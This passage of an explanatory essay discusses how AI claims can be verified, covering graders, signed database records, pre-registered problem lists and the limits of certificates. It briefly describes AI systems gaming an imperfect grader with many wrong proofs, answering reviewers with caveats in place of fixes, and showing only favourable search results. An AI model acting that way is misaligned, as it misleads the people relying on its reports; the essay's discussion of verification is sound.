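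An imperfect grader also becomes less useful when a prover can try many times. If it accepts 5% of wrong proofs and its mistakes are independent, a model that submits 100 different wrong proofs has a 99% chance of getting at least one accepted. A proof assistant is much safer to train against because it almost never accepts an invalid proof. Outside mathematics, an AI system may not fix the faults that a grader finds. The research agent, for example, mostly responded to its AI reviewers by adding caveats.

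### Signed records

An AI system that looks things up or runs programs can sometimes show that it did so. Suppose it tells a doctor that a hospital database lists a patient as allergic to penicillin. The database could attach a digital signature to its reply, using a secret key that the AI system does not have. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the reply came from the database and that nobody has altered it.

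The signature rules out an invented reply, but the database may contain a mistake, or the AI system may have looked up the wrong patient. The system might also have run five searches and shown the doctor only the one that supported its answer. The database could make this harder by numbering its replies to each user, so a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing search.

Signed records could have settled parts of the Navier–Stokes dispute. In August, Alpöge and Buckmaster could have published a digital fingerprint of their drafts, a short code that reveals nothing about a document but changes if anyone edits it. By releasing the drafts later, they could have proved that they had them in August. OpenAI could have had an outside service record every page that its agents read. Neither record would show what the model was trained on, and OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out some influence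 through training.

A company could similarly account for its model's unreported failures by publishing the list of problems before the model attempts them. Leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance since 2005, partly so that unsuccessful trials cannot be hidden. If OpenAI had published such a list before its October release, outsiders could have counted the failures themselves.

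### What no certificate can cover

Someone always has to check whether a formal statement matches what people mean. A mathematician can prove in Lean that two definitions of Yang–Mills theory are equivalent, but she still has to judge whether either describes the theory physicists use. This comparison is more reliable when more people make it independently, but no program can make it for them unless someone has already written the intended meaning in a formal language.

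Certificates also depend on measurements when a claim is about the physical world. An engineer can prove that a bridge with certain dimensions, made of steel of a certain strength, will carry 40 tonnes, but the proof doesn't show that the supplier delivered steel of that strength. Similarly, a digital signature can show that a reading came from a particular thermometer, but if the thermometer is above a radiator, the reading will be too high for the room.

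It is especially hard to certify that something did not happen. OpenAI could show an auditor every record it has, and the auditor still could not be sure that nobody had described the rivals' work to a colleague in an unrecorded conversation. A forecaster can prove when she made a prediction but not that it will come true. If the sailor who survived the shipwreck had signed and dated his account of the captain's death, the widow could be certain that he had told the story, but not that it was true.
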